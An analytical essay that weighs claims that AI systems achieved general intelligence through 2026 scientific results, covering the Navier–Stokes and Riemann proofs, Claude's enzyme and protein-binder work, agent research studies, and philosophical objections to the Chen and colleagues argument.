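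The similar method is weak evidence of copying, because Córdoba and Martínez-Zoroa had published theirs and OpenAI's agents could read a stored copy of the internet. Clay's published problem statement lists the forced versions, and OpenAI says it gave its agents all four versions. OpenAI's system also produced a blow-up for the Euler equations without any force, which Alpöge and Buckmaster had not claimed. Bubeck described the method as totally different from theirs, although *Finite-time blowup of the IPM equation from smooth initial data without forcing* (2026) describes a construction that also adds localized oscillations to earlier solutions. None of this rules out influence through training data, and outsiders can rely only on OpenAI's own statements about that.

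The rumour may have helped. Willison compares the case to computer security, where a rumour that a program has a flaw can be enough for others to find it, because they know that a search will succeed. Mathematicians working on a famous problem usually lack that assurance.

### One result, several systems

An unreleased model stronger than Astra discovered the Navier–Stokes proof. That model had, by OpenAI's account, been in training only since 28 August, and OpenAI switched its agents to a version with more training during the effort. Astra then took 17 hours to translate the proof into Lean and verify it.

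Astra's part was still impressive. Turning existing proofs into a form that a computer can check is one of the ten tasks in the bet between Marcus and Brundage, though their task requires a system to handle arbitrary proofs and Astra converted only one. But someone who cites the discovery as evidence that Astra is AGI credits Astra with another model's work.

Listing the year's successes as achievements of "AI" makes the same mistake on a larger scale. The Riemann proof, for example, came from an unreleased version of Claude, according to UA.News. A claim that AGI has arrived needs one system with broad ability, and successes by different systems don't show that any one of them has it.

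It is also unclear what should count as the system. The group that found the proof had about 10,000 agents running at once, and they could run code and message each other. Comparing the whole group with an individual mathematician would be misleading because no mathematician has 10,000 copies of herself. It would also be misleading to compare her with a single agent, since none of them solved the problem alone.

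### What people did

OpenAI's staff chose the problems, wrote the prompts and decided where to spend the computing power. They had separate groups of agents work on the versions that require proving smoothness and the versions that require proving breakdown. They also assigned easier problems, including Euler. When nearly 100 agents solved the unforced Euler problem in about 50 hours, staff judged Navier–Stokes the most promising target, moved agents to it from other problems and showed them the Euler solution. Later, staff used Codex to collect the most useful insights from each group and shared them with the other groups, including the one that succeeded.

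The mathematicians did the work of a research director. Nothing in OpenAI's account suggests that a person supplied a mathematical idea, and the hints drew on the agents' own results. But the announcement describes the prompts without reproducing them, so readers cannot check how much the hints helped. Choosing which partial result to follow up is also a large part of research. Quanta's description of the agents as "autonomous" but under the mathematicians' direction seems about right.

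People contributed more mathematics in the other well-documented cases. Alpöge and Buckmaster's porous-media paper, *Extending the Córdoba-Martínez-Zoroa IPM Blow-Up to Uniformly Space-Time Smooth Forcing* (2026), reports that Claude identified the key elements of the earlier proof and reproduced it. Claude then produced an overly complicated proof of the new result, which the human authors simplified with many of their own ideas. Alpöge says he guided the work on the Riemann hypothesis to a promising analogy, after which Claude "far outpaced me near the finish line" (quoted by Mowshowitz). The mathematician Steven Strogatz compared Alpöge and Claude to "a very skillful jockey riding a really fast horse".

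### Cost and attempts

OpenAI reported more figures than companies usually do:

| | Navier–Stokes | All problems attempted |
|---|---|---|
| Time to the proof | About 88 hours from the first launch | – |
| Lean translation and check | 17 hours | – |
| Messages between agents | 2.7 million | 4.9 million |
| Output tokens (pieces of text) | About 130 billion | About 300 billion |

At roughly three-quarters of a word per token, 130 billion tokens is about 100 billion words, which would take a person more than 700 years to read without a break. Axios' *OpenAI's historic math solution overshadowed by credit controversy* (2026) reports that OpenAI's executives put the cost in the "millions of dollars". Willison calculates that 300 billion output tokens would cost $15 million at Astra's public prices. At those prices, the Navier–Stokes share would cost about $6.5 million, although nobody outside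 OpenAI knows what the internal model costs to run.

The expense doesn't count against the proof, but it limits what one can infer about other problems, because few scientific questions will attract millions of dollars of computing in a week. Costs may well fall, as they have for earlier models, but someone would still need to show that this result can be achieved cheaply.

Failed attempts don't count against the proof, since nobody reaches a correct 166-page proof by lucky guessing, but they do matter for judging how reliable the system is. OpenAI tried all six Millennium problems then open and announced a solution to one. It also tried "a few other high-impact problems" and some easier ones, but didn't say how many of them its agents solved or how many groups worked on Navier–Stokes.

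### From one conjecture to 722 manuscripts

Before the Navier–Stokes result, OpenAI announced on 20 May 2026 that a model had resolved Paul Erdős's unit distance conjecture, which Understanding AI calls the first "somewhat famous" problem that an LLM had resolved. Erdős asked how many pairs among n points on a flat surface can be exactly one unit apart. Four points can have five such pairs if they form two equilateral triangles that share a side. He conjectured that the maximum number of pairs grows only slightly faster than n, so that for any ε above zero it stays below n^(1+ε) once n is large enough. The conjecture fits in a line or two, so confirming that a formal statement matches it is much easier than doing the same for Clay's conditions on fluids.

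On 6 October OpenAI released 722 manuscripts. They covered hundreds of problems in number theory, algebraic geometry and other fields, and reported advances related to three of the five remaining Millennium problems, according to Hindustan Times' *AI Solved One Math Problem and Everyone Freaked Out*. Kontorovich wrote that one advance, concerning the Riemann hypothesis, would have earned a human "an instant Fields Medal", the best-known award in mathematics. Like the Navier–Stokes result, the manuscripts came from an unreleased model, not Astra. Many had Lean proofs, but OpenAI warned that results without one could contain errors, according to The Next Web.

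The manuscripts form 372 groups of results, from about 4,000 problems. For several reasons, the ratio of these numbers, 9.3%, is a misleading estimate of the share of open problems the model solves.

The two numbers measure different things. A group of results may contain several manuscripts on one question, or one idea that answers several questions. It may also contain only partial progress, as the October work on the Riemann hypothesis did. Understanding AI counts 706 significant results in the same release, so even the numerator depends on what one counts.

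The rate also depends on which problems were among the 4,000, which is Majumdar's point about the mix of tasks. Experts have tried and failed to solve some open problems for a century, while others are open only because nobody has seriously tried them. Suppose 1,000 of the 4,000 were easy, and the model solved 350 of those and 22 of the 3,000 hard ones. Its overall rate would be 372/4,000, or 9.3%, but it would have solved 35% of the easy problems and less than 1% of the hard ones.

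A system that gets ten times as many attempts at one problem as at another will look better on the first, even if the two are equally hard. The total number of solved problems can also change, because mathematicians may find a mistake in a manuscript that has no Lean proof or discover that somebody had already published the answer.

Epoch AI's FrontierMath Erdős runs avoid some of these difficulties by using 68 open problems and a fixed budget, so a success rate has a clear meaning for that list at that budget. It is a less precise guide to other problems. If a model solved seven of the 68, its rate would be about 10%, but its true rate on similar problems could plausibly be anywhere from 5% to 20%.

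### Objections to the laboratories and doubts about the reasoning

These announcements angered many mathematicians. More than two dozen Fields medallists signed an open letter, "A Severe Misalignment of AI in Mathematics", warning that the industry's rush to solve problems threatened to undermine the purpose of mathematics. Hindustan Times reports that OpenAI has since helped assemble an independent group of leading mathematicians to advise it.

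The letter warns about what the companies are doing to mathematics. It does not claim that the proofs are wrong, and a proof that damages the profession may still be an impressive piece of reasoning. Brian Conrad of Stanford University also objected to conduct, calling it "frankly completely outrageous" that Alpöge had released a proof of the Riemann hypothesis without fully understanding it. Conrad's former student Alessandro Masullo had spent almost 12 years on a separate proof and avoided AI, partly because he feared a model might reuse his ideas without credit.

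Some complaints about conduct weaken the evidence, because they concern who had which idea. An anonymous Belgian researcher objects in *Navier–Stokes, AI and the future of research in mathematics* (2026) that OpenAI's manuscript names only "OPENAI" as its author. This makes it impossible to separate the agents' contribution from that of the staff or of earlier mathematicians. The allegation about Codex drafts is similar. If the drafts had influenced the model, the proof would be just as correct but would be weaker evidence of the model's originality.

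The originality of the reasoning is harder to settle than its correctness. Fefferman wrote in the official problem description that standard methods seemed inadequate and that a solution would probably need "some deep, new ideas". The forced Navier–Stokes proof looks less novel than that, since its general approach was already in print. Tao similarly described Alpöge and Buckmaster's related work as pushing one of the major promising approaches further. Sceptics can reasonably say that the AI extended a human programme, but so does most human mathematics. Córdoba, who co-founded the programme, told Scientific American that he and Martínez-Zoroa were "a little bit in shock", so the remaining work was evidently not trivial to the people who knew it best.

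The Riemann proof contains a better candidate for an original idea. Stepanov had already proved a version of the hypothesis in a simpler setting using multiplicity, the number of times a root repeats. Multiplicity has no obvious equivalent for whole numbers. Alpöge's early ideas led the pair to consider replacing it with chains of theta lifts, a technique for turning one highly symmetric function into another. Claude then proposed that a sum over X numbers would need a chain of √X lifts, or a thousand lifts for a million numbers. Alpöge thought this would make fellow mathematicians "fall out of their chairs".

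He is describing his own result, so others will want to judge it for themselves. According to Understanding AI, the proof is still too long and rough for mathematicians to say whether its ideas will be useful elsewhere.

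## Checking claims about experimental science and whole research projects

A computer can check a proof because every step follows fixed rules, but it can't certify that an enzyme edits genes or that a drug slows a disease. Someone has to make the molecule, try it on cells and measure what happens. Even then, a contaminated sample can look like a success, and a real effect can be too small to distinguish from random variation. Scientists therefore add controls (comparison samples that should show no effect), repeat the experiment and wait to see whether other laboratories get the same result.

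False alarms become a bigger problem when an AI system searches through thousands of candidates. Suppose a system proposes 1,000 molecules, ten of which work, and a laboratory test detects all ten but also wrongly passes 5% of the others. About 60 molecules will pass, and five out of six of those will not work. A company that announced a success because a molecule passed would usually be wrong, even though the test is correct for 95% of the molecules.

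Testing is also only part of a research project. A biologist who wonders why some bacteria survive a virus has to go through roughly six stages:

1. choosing a question, which means deciding that this survival is worth a year of work;
2. forming a hypothesis, such as that an unfamiliar gene destroys the virus's DNA;
3. designing an experiment, perhaps by deleting the gene and keeping an unaltered strain for comparison;
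4. running it, by growing both strains, infecting them and counting the survivors;
5. interpreting the result, including whether the altered strain died for some other reason;
6. judging whether the finding is new and solid enough to publish, or whether to start again.

So far, AI systems have shown the most ability in the middle stages of research, working towards a goal that people have set. There is much less evidence that they can choose a good question or recognize when an answer isn't good enough.

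### Olympiad questions and research tasks

In *FrontierScience*, Wang, Lin and colleagues at OpenAI (2026) tried to measure the difference between answering science questions and solving the problems that come up in research. OpenAI released their benchmark in December 2025. Its Olympiad part has 100 public questions with short answers, written by former medallists and national team coaches. One question describes how two drugs change the length of a gene's RNA in human cells and asks what process controls the change. The answer is the speed at which an enzyme copies the gene.

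The Research part has 60 public tasks, 20 each in physics, chemistry and biology. Scientists based them on their own specialities and intended each to take at least three to five hours. Every task is marked out of ten, and an answer needs seven points to count as a success. On a chemistry task about a family of dyes, an answer earns a full point for explaining why the traditional method of making them gives chemists little control over certain positions in the molecule, and half a point for mentioning the method's limits without that detail. GPT-5 marks the answers, and the team reports that its marks did not differ meaningfully from human ones.

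At launch the best model, GPT-5.2, scored 77% on the Olympiad part and 25% on the Research part. OpenAI has replaced GPT-5.2 several times since, so these scores are a poor guide to the gap today.

Luck in the choice of questions cannot explain a gap of 52 points, but the marking could explain some of it. Each answer's points are converted to a pass or a fail, so a model that always earned 6.5 points would score 0%, while one that always earned seven would score 100%. Wang and colleagues did not test human specialists on either part, so the benchmark doesn't show whether 25% is far below a good scientist's score or close to it. More reasoning raised GPT-5.2's Research score from 18% to 25%, which suggests that some of the difficulty was ordinary problem solving.

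The gap does show that the models of late 2025 were much worse at giving a full, correct analysis than at reaching a single right answer. It is weaker evidence about research as a whole, because both parts start with a problem that somebody has already stated. Wang and colleagues acknowledge that their benchmark puts little weight on proposing ideas and involves no laboratory work. *OpenProblemBench* (2026) makes the related criticism that such benchmarks test only prerequisites for research, because the examiner already has the expected result.

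Newer benchmarks are designed to cover more of a project. *FrontierPhysics* (2026) reconstructs whole projects from physicists' own research, and each contributor writes the marking scheme for their task. It notes that FrontierScience's research tasks give no marks for reviewing the literature or writing up the results.

### Who chooses the question?

OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026) sorts the work that the company's researchers give to coding agents into six phases, from deciding what to work on to communicating the results. Agents did more of every kind of work in August 2026 than in January, but high-level planning was still "a minimal fraction" of the text they produced.

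Counting text understates the importance of planning, because a decision to drop a project can take one sentence while the code for an experiment takes thousands of lines. But OpenAI also says that people set its research priorities, judge which ideas to pursue and decide whether to scale up a system. So the company had not yet automated these decisions, even though it had strong reasons to. This doesn't prove that the models would choose badly.

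### Forming a hypothesis: the enzyme dispute

On 23 September 2026, Anthropic's *Claude discovers a novel enzyme system with CRISPR-like repeats* (2026) announced the first result from the company's new biology laboratory. The enzymes are reverse transcriptases, which copy RNA into DNA. CRISPR is a bacterial defence system that scientists turned into a gene-editing tool, and it has a distinctive pattern of repeated DNA. Anthropic claimed that Claude had found a system with similar repeats, "with only high-level direction from our scientists".

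Goel (2026), in *Claude AI discovers CRISPR-like gene-editing system*, describes how about 950 Claude agents examined more than 200,000 reverse transcriptases over 21 hours, selected about 3,500 systems and narrowed them to 20. One agent, reading raw DNA from a virus that infects bacteria, noticed a repeating pattern beside a reverse transcriptase gene. It counted the repeats, measured the gaps between them and searched the literature for earlier descriptions. Anthropic named the system ART, for array-associated reverse transcriptase.

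The most interesting part is that Claude noticed the repeats. Yoon, Athukoralage and colleagues explain in *Autonomous AI agents discover reverse transcriptases with tandem repeat arrays* that an ordinary search program sorts sequences by features its designers chose in advance, so it misses any oddity they did not think of. Human experts catch such oddities by looking, but they cannot look at billions of sequences. If Claude picked out the repeats without having learned about them from anyone, it did a small but real piece of scientific work that usually needs an expert.

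Days later Mario Rodríguez Mestre, a computational biologist at the University of Copenhagen, said he and his colleagues had been studying the same enzymes for four years. He had also used Claude throughout much of that work, according to *Did Anthropic’s artificial intelligence really make a scientific discovery on its own?* (2026), a New York Times report carried by The Irish Times. He had given it drafts of his dissertation and of a paper about the system, which his group nicknamed "jumbotrons".

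| Part of the work | What Claude did | What people did |
|---|---|---|
| Question | Chose which leads to follow | Asked for unusual reverse transcriptases and supplied five examples |
| Search | Wrote its own software and ranked the candidates | Collected the DNA and built the databases |
| Hypothesis | Linked the enzyme to the repeats and a neighbouring gene | Mestre's group says it made this link over a year earlier |
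| Evidence | Found and analysed data from a 2022 experiment | Other scientists produced those data, and Anthropic's staff ran new laboratory tests |
| Function of the system | Not established | Not established |

Mestre's account raises two issues: whether the finding was new and whether Claude reached it independently. On the first, Anthropic accepts that earlier research had identified the enzyme, and claims credit only for the repeats and the neighbouring gene. Scripps News' *Anthropic's 'Claude-led' CRISPR-like discovery is sparking controversy* reports that Mestre told CNN his unpublished work contains "essentially the same finding". Seth Shipman, a bioengineer in San Francisco, said that Mestre had been discussing the systems with his group for years and that many specialists knew of them. The finding therefore seems to have been unpublished but already known to some of the people who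 study these enzymes.

Independence matters more for judging Claude's ability. A student who works out a known theorem without help shows more talent than one who half-remembers a teacher's notes. Mestre suspects that Anthropic trained later models on what he uploaded. He points out that the repeats are hard to tell from random DNA, and that the agents found them very quickly and then turned to the same 2022 data his group had analysed and shared with Claude. Anthropic replies that it did not train Claude on user transcripts and that its biologists cannot see them. NDTV's *Did AI Discover A New Gene-Editing Tool?* reports that there is no established evidence that Anthropic used his work.

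Yoon and colleagues, who all work at Anthropic, offer some evidence that the model, Mythos 5, can detect repeated DNA for itself. In the record of the session, the agent examines the DNA and picks out the repeats, and the team found signals inside the model that respond to repeated DNA. This doesn't fully answer Mestre, because a model that had learned about the system could also be quicker to treat those repeats as important. A cleaner test would run the same search on newly collected DNA that nobody has discussed with Claude.

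Comparing Claude's 21 hours with Mestre's four years would also be misleading, because he spent that time studying the system as well as finding it. Nobody yet knows what ART does. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, suggested that it might be a new way to edit genes but called the result "preliminary", according to Hindustan Times' *Anthropic unveils discovery of new enzyme system spotted by Claude model*. Aaron Engelhart of the University of Minnesota found the results very interesting but told CNN that they "don't demonstrate gene editing".

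### Designing and running experiments

The strongest laboratory evidence in Claude's favour comes from designing binders, small proteins that attach tightly to a chosen target, as many drugs do. Anthropic's *Claude accelerates protein design* reports that the company asked two models, Opus 4.8 and Mythos Preview, to design new binders for 15 targets, with little human help after the first prompt. The Next Web's *Anthropic says Claude designed working protein binders* reports that two outside firms, Adaptyv Bio and Twist Bioscience, made and tested the proteins. The models produced binders for 14 of the 15 targets, according to eWeek's *Anthropic Says Claude Designed Protein Binders Validated in Lab Tests* (2026).

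More than 20% of the designs worked, whereas Anthropic puts the typical rate in the field at 10 to 15%. But the success rate ranged from 90% on one target to 0% on another, so the average depends heavily on which targets the company picked. Many of them had already been studied extensively, which allowed comparison with published results but also gave the models more earlier work to draw on than they would have had for an obscure protein.

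The outside tests still make this better evidence than the enzyme announcement. Adaptyv Bio is a commercial partner, but whether a protein binds to its target is much more objective than whether an idea is original, and it doesn't depend on how Anthropic describes the protein. Credit for the success also belongs to more than one system. Adaptyv Bio describes this kind of work as a process in which a general model plans the campaign, specialist models predict and design the protein structures, and a laboratory does the measuring. A binder is only an early step towards a drug, which must be safe and effective in patients.

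Human scientists carry out all the experiments in Anthropic's own laboratory. OpenAI and the biotechnology company Ginkgo Bioworks have gone further by connecting an AI model to a laboratory run largely by robots. Scientific American's *AI-designed experiments run by robots hint at a new approach to biology* reports that the model could design real experiments and refine them over successive rounds. Robots thus reduce the need for manual work, at least in procedures that engineers have already automated.

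AI agents have also struggled with much simpler tasks. Laura Luebbert and her team asked several research agents, including Claude and GPT, to retrieve genetic sequences from a public database of viruses. Even the strongest models were not consistently accurate enough to build a reliable dataset. Accuracy rose to nearly 100% when the team gave them a dedicated retrieval tool. The failure was easy to fix once noticed, but a scientist who trusted the original dataset could have drawn a false conclusion even from a sound analysis.

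### Interpreting results and judging their worth

In *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?*, Kirgis, Kapoor and colleagues (2026) tested whether agents could take a project from a research question to a publishable paper. They chose AI research, where experiments run on computers, so the agents had no laboratory work to do but still had to make the difficult decisions about what to try and what the results mean.

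Kirgis and colleagues obtained two papers that human researchers had submitted to NeurIPS, a leading machine-learning conference, but had not yet made public. They gave an agent each paper's central question without hints about promising approaches. The agent had six days, $3,000 of model use, further credits for running experiments, and full web access. The original authors then graded the agent's paper as they would a conference submission. Kirgis and colleagues call this a shadow evaluation. Its main advantages are that the agent cannot look up the findings and that the graders have spent months on the same question.

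Claude Opus 4.8 did the work in both main runs. It reviewed the literature, repaired faulty computing environments and ran hundreds of experiments. The researchers had to fix one software bug, but the agents otherwise did the engineering without help. Most of the study's collaborators had expected the agents to get stuck on errors.

The authors nevertheless rejected both papers, scoring the first 2 and the second 1 on a scale from 1 to 6. The first question was about the personas that LLMs adopt and how to control them. The agent had planned 42 hours of exploration but settled on a method after five hours. David Africa, one of the original authors, called the agent's experimental choices "bizarre", and the reviewers objected that it seemed to have hand-picked the personality traits it studied.

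The second question was how to detect when a model that makes predictions from tables is given data unlike its training data. The agent tried a few signals from inside the model, found that none helped, and concluded that no useful signal existed there. Viet Nguyen, an author of the original paper, called this "a huge leap". The agent failed at the fifth stage, interpretation, because the experiments ran correctly but could not support its conclusion.

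The agents also made poor use of good advice. Each could send its draft to an AI reviewer, and the reviewer for the second paper pointed out that failure on six hand-made statistics did not rule out other statistics. None of the roughly fifteen rounds of self-review ended in an acceptance. The agents responded by adding caveats and narrowing their claims, when they needed to rethink the experiments. Both finished with more than half of their model budget unspent. The final papers also exceeded the conference's nine-page limit, which could have got them rejected automatically.

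It is premature to conclude that the models can recognize bad research but cannot produce good research. Both papers were bad, so a reviewer that rejected everything would have done just as well, as Kirgis and colleagues point out.

The researchers also acknowledge other limits of the study. The graders knew that an AI had written the papers, and might have preferred their own approach to the question. Some were also co-authors of the study. The agents had six days for work that had taken people months, although this does little to explain the failures of agents that stopped with money left over. Repeating one project with another model, GPT-5.6 Sol, in OpenAI's own software produced similar failures, so the problem was probably not specific to Claude or its harness.

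The most serious limit is the small number of papers. Even if agents could write an acceptable paper three times in ten, two attempts would both fail 49% of the time (0.7 × 0.7). The study therefore cannot give a useful estimate of how often agents succeed, and newer models have come out since. Its detailed record of how the agents failed is more useful, because the same mistakes recurred across different questions and models.

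Some evidence points the other way. Kirgis and colleagues cite an AI-generated paper from the company Sakana that passed blind review for a conference workshop in 2025, and another from Intology that a major language conference accepted, though people helped prepare the manuscript. They give good reasons not to rely on such acceptances. When NeurIPS had two committees judge the same papers, they disagreed on about a quarter of the decisions. A developer can also submit many papers and mention only the one that got in, although Sakana did disclose that its paper was one of three.

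### OpenAI's automated research intern

On 6 September 2026, less than a month after the date on Kirgis and colleagues' paper, OpenAI made a more favourable claim about the same kind of work. It said that, by its own measurements, it had reached its goal of building an automated "research intern". By this it means a system that works under people's direction and can complete clearly specified pieces of research, some of which would take a skilled researcher a few days.

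The claim is compatible with the two rejected papers. An intern in OpenAI's sense gets a well-defined task, while Kirgis and colleagues deliberately left their task open-ended. A system can be very useful on well-defined tasks and still fail at open-ended ones, as many human interns would.

OpenAI's figures are also less favourable than its headline. Over the previous six months, people had stepped in at least once in more than half of the successful tasks that would take a human four to eight hours. Those tasks are much shorter than the few days in the definition, and OpenAI says that agents need more steering as tasks become more complex. The figure leaves out failed tasks. An AI classifier judged which tasks had succeeded, and OpenAI excluded those with uncertain outcomes. These are reasonable choices for an early measurement, but outsiders cannot check how much they affect the result.

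By mid-August, OpenAI's research staff were using 3.1 working days of agent time for every day of human work. eWeek's *OpenAI’s AI Research Intern Is Here* rightly treats this as a measure of how much work people hand over, since three agents that each spend a day on a dead end add three days to the total. The intervention figure is more informative, but a single correction might be a trivial clarification or might mean that a researcher noticed the agent was testing the wrong thing. OpenAI did not publish how many corrections were of each kind, and how close its intern is to doing research alone depends largely on that breakdown.

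## Judging the step from scientific reasoning to general intelligence

A pocket calculator beats everyone at long division, and nobody concludes that it is generally intelligent. Success in science is far more impressive, but it still takes an argument to get from there to AGI. Chen, Belkin and colleagues (2026), in *Does AI already have human-level intelligence?*, offer the fullest one. This is the Nature Comment by the four San Diego academics, and its reasoning runs roughly as follows:

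1. General intelligence means ability across many domains, with real strength in each. It does not require perfection, mastery of every field or a humanlike way of thinking.
2. Individual people have general intelligence.
3. We recognize it in people from what they say and do, without looking inside their heads, and we should judge machines in the same way.
4. The best LLMs converse like people and perform like experts in several fields, which is more than we ask of most people before we call them intelligent.
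5. General intelligence explains this behaviour better than any rival explanation does.
6. The best LLMs therefore have general intelligence.

Step 1 is meant to separate general intelligence from superintelligence. Chen says people often confuse the two. A researcher in Nautilus' *Looking for Signs of Intelligence in Chatbots* says a superintelligent system would have to be "superhuman and flawless", a standard no person meets. Step 2 sounds obvious, but the four acknowledge that some people deny it and set that view aside.

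Step 5 is an inference to the best explanation, which means accepting a hypothesis because it explains the evidence better than its rivals. If the street and the roofs are wet in the morning, you conclude that it rained, since a burst pipe would not have wet the roofs. You could still be wrong if you overlooked another explanation. Much of the serious criticism of Chen and colleagues concerns explanations other than general intelligence that they may have overlooked or underrated.

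### How far up the three tiers have models climbed?

Step 4 rests on three tiers of evidence: adequate conversation, expert performance and revolutionary discovery. For the first tier, Johnson cites a March 2025 study in which judges took GPT-4.5 for a human 73% of the time, much more often than they did the actual humans. The judges were therefore probably responding to something besides intelligence, such as a relaxed style of chatting. Quattrociocchi and colleagues add that an earlier chatbot, Eugene Goostman, reportedly passed a Turing test by exploiting superficial cues and gullible judges.

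The second tier includes olympiad medals and doctoral-level problem solving, which models have clearly achieved. It also includes competent creative and practical reasoning, where the evidence is mixed, as the models' failures on Epoch AI's office tasks suggest. A defender of the claim that AGI has arrived could fairly say that many intelligent people would not meet Epoch's standard either.

Chen and colleagues did not claim in February that models had reached the third tier, and their argument does not depend on it. The best candidate since then is the Riemann proof. It is hard enough, but Alpöge and Claude produced it together, and mathematicians cannot yet say whether its ideas will be useful elsewhere. OpenAI's agents needed less mathematical help with Navier–Stokes, but they extended an approach that people had already published. No result in experimental science is close to the third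 tier, since nobody knows what Claude's enzyme system does. So a model working with a mathematician has probably reached the third tier in mathematics, but no model has clearly reached it alone or in another science.

Reaching the third tier also adds less to the case than one might expect, because the tiers mostly measure depth, while the definition in step 1 also requires breadth. Proving a second great theorem does not make a system broader. The new proofs do help Chen and colleagues by making it harder to argue that models only repeat what they have read.

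### Six objections and the authors' replies

Critics have long called LLMs "stochastic parrots" that merely recombine patterns from their training data. As Johnson describes the objection, such systems must fail on truly new problems. But the best models no longer fail on them. Their training data did not contain a proof of the Riemann hypothesis, and ARC-AGI-3's private games were new to Astra, although it may have practised on similar ones. Chen and colleagues can therefore reply that the parrot theory's prediction was wrong.

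A more careful version of the objection says that LLMs can interpolate, or fill in the gaps between examples they have seen, but can't extrapolate beyond them. In *Do LLMs already have human-level intelligence?*, a thread on the philosophy blog Leiter Reports, one commenter accepts this but adds that most human work, including most science, is interpolation too. Another points out that the distinction is hard to apply when examples have many features. Suppose a new example has a 99% chance of falling within the familiar range on each of 1,000 independent features. The chance that it does so on all 1,000 is 0.99^1000, or about 1 in 23,000, so nearly every new example counts as extrapolation. The objection then comes down to a judgement about how original the models' ideas are.

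Other critics say that LLMs have no world model, meaning no internal representation of how things behave outside text. Daily Nous' *Is Artificial General Intelligence Here?* quotes the authors' reply that a world model requires only "the ability to predict what would happen if circumstances differed". By this low standard, anyone who knows that a dropped egg would break and a dropped sock would not has a model of eggs, socks and floors. Ali Hasan, commenting on the same page, notes that the reply conflicts with John Searle's Chinese room and doesn't address it. In that thought experiment, a man who knows no Chinese answers questions in Chinese by following a rule book, so he could answer every "what if" question correctly without understanding any of them.

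Yet it also seems wrong to say that LLMs have no world model. Astra's program for predicting the effects of its moves in ARC-AGI-3 is a world model by most standards, though of a small and orderly world. Models seem to know the everyday world less well. According to a commenter on Leiter Reports, the statistician Gary Smith asked current models in early 2026 to draw a possum and label some of its body parts. They drew the animal well but placed the labels more or less at random, with "ear" pointing to a foot. Another commenter blames the way developers add vision to models already trained on language, and expects them to fix the problem. The objection therefore holds only in a weaker form, that the models' knowledge of the physical world is unreliable.

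Chen and colleagues concede that LLMs do not form independent goals and usually act only when a user gives them a task. But they argue that "intelligence does not require autonomy", and compare an LLM to an oracle that answers accurately but only when asked. Will Conner, another commenter on Daily Nous, objects that a generally intelligent system plausibly must be able to form new goals in new situations, in which case LLMs lack something essential.

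The reply is convincing for the overall goal, since an engineer who builds only what her boss assigns is no less intelligent for it. It is less convincing for decisions within the task. If she discovers that the riverbank cannot support the bridge she was assigned, she has to propose another design or site, and we would doubt the intelligence of an engineer who never could. Kirgis and colleagues saw a weakness of this kind when their agents responded to fundamental criticism by adding caveats to their papers instead of rethinking the experiments.

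Chen and colleagues call the demand for a body an "anthropocentric bias". They argue that people would consider an alien intelligent even if it communicated only by radio, and that Stephen Hawking's physical limitations did not diminish his intelligence. Conner replies that Hawking did have a body, and that the concern is whether a mind can become generally intelligent without an environment that responds to its actions. Hawking's case shows that a developed mind needs very little movement, but not how a mind develops. LLMs do get some feedback when they run code, play games or direct robots in a laboratory. A body therefore seems unnecessary for cognitive ability in general, though the lack of one may explain particular gaps, such as not knowing where a possum's ears are.

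The reply about bodies also conflicts with the authors' definition of general intelligence. Daniel Story points out on Daily Nous that they start from a common one, "a system that can do almost all cognitive tasks that a human can do". This already measures systems against humans, so they can't consistently dismiss a requirement as bias because it comes from what humans do. The radio alien might be intelligent and still fall short of AGI under this definition because it lacks motor control.

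The four could reasonably answer that motor control is not a cognitive task, or that "almost all" leaves room for exceptions. But they would then need to say which tasks they are excluding, and why, before looking at what LLMs can do. Otherwise, they could exclude whatever LLMs turn out to be bad at. Story is right about the wording, but the four could fix it without giving up their argument.

A different kind of objection is that LLMs learn inefficiently. They need vast amounts of data, while children can learn a concept from a few examples. Chen and colleagues reply that a chess master who took ten years to reach a given level is as good as one who took a single year. The two players are equally good at chess, but Chollet would call the faster learner more intelligent, so the two sides mean different things by "intelligent".

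The chess example also omits the factual question of how well a model learns once it is in use. Astra needed fewer moves than the human baseline to learn most levels of ARC-AGI-3, at least with its memory features on. It is less clear that such learning lasts, since the Forrester analysts saw Astra learn only within a single session. To become a chess master, a player has to retain what they learn from one day to the next, however many years they train.

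Finally, LLMs sometimes state falsehoods with complete confidence. Chen and colleagues reply that people also have false memories and biases and often assert them confidently. That is a good answer to anyone who thinks errors alone rule out intelligence, but it doesn't address a difference that one commenter on Daily Nous describes. A philosophy professor can say roughly where her answers are likely to be weak, and her mistakes tend to be in those places. The commenter thinks an LLM's mistakes are completely unpredictable, which is probably too strong.

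Quattrociocchi and colleagues cite a similar experiment from 2025, in which people and LLMs judged the reliability of news sources under identical conditions. They often reached the same verdicts. When the evidence was thin or conflicting, people tended to lower their confidence or withhold judgement, while the models tended to stay confident, though newer models may do better.

Confident errors matter especially when judging general intelligence from scientific reasoning. In mathematics, the proof checker Lean can catch a mistake before anyone relies on it, and the model can try again. Someone who asks a model for advice on a divorce or a damp wall has no such check. Confident errors that do little harm in mathematics could therefore make a model unfit for much of what people use their intelligence for.

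### Could AGI be impossible?

In *Why machines will still not rule the world*, Landgrebe and Smith (2026) argue that no machine can ever be generally intelligent. If they are right, no achievement in science could show that one is. They argue that human intelligence, and the world in which people use it, are complex systems that never settle into a stable pattern, and that mathematics can describe such systems only partially and for limited purposes. They conclude that no computer can reproduce the whole of human intelligence, because computers can only run mathematical models.

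The formal core of Landgrebe and Smith's argument is a property called ergodicity. In an ergodic process, the average for one case over a long time equals the average over many cases. They borrow an example of a non-ergodic process from the physicist Ole Peters, a gamble that multiplies a player's money by 1.5 or by 0.6 with equal chances. If a large crowd stakes £100 each, the average after one round is (150 + 60)/2 = £105, so the gamble looks profitable. But someone who keeps playing will win about as often as she loses, and one win and one loss leave her with 100 × 1.5 × 0.6 = £90. Nearly everyone who plays for long enough loses almost everything, even though the average across the crowd keeps rising.

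Machine learning has trouble with such processes because a model's error on past data is a reliable guide to its error on new data only if both come from the same distribution. Landgrebe and Smith hold that human life never meets this condition, so a model trained on the past can always encounter something its training did not prepare it for.

This is a good reason for caution, but it does not prove that AGI is impossible. A system without a guarantee of success may still succeed, and people have no guarantee either. The gamble is not ergodic, but anyone can model it with simple arithmetic. Landgrebe and Smith say that this does not carry over to real complex systems, so their argument also depends on the claim that the real world has too few recurring patterns for a machine to learn from.

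Landgrebe and Smith also accept that the mind is entirely physical and that the human brain responds well to unprecedented situations without any preparation. So at least one physical system can do this without a complete mathematical model of its surroundings, and they would have to show why an artificial system could not. The lack of a complete model of the brain does not rule out such a system, because a machine could have the same abilities without copying the brain, as aircraft fly without flapping their wings.

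Some of Landgrebe and Smith's opponents argue that a powerful enough computer could simulate any finite physical system, including a brain. Landgrebe and Smith answer that this principle is unproven, and that nobody could measure the starting state of the roughly 10^26 particles involved. That is a strong objection to copying a brain particle by particle, which LLM developers are not trying to do.

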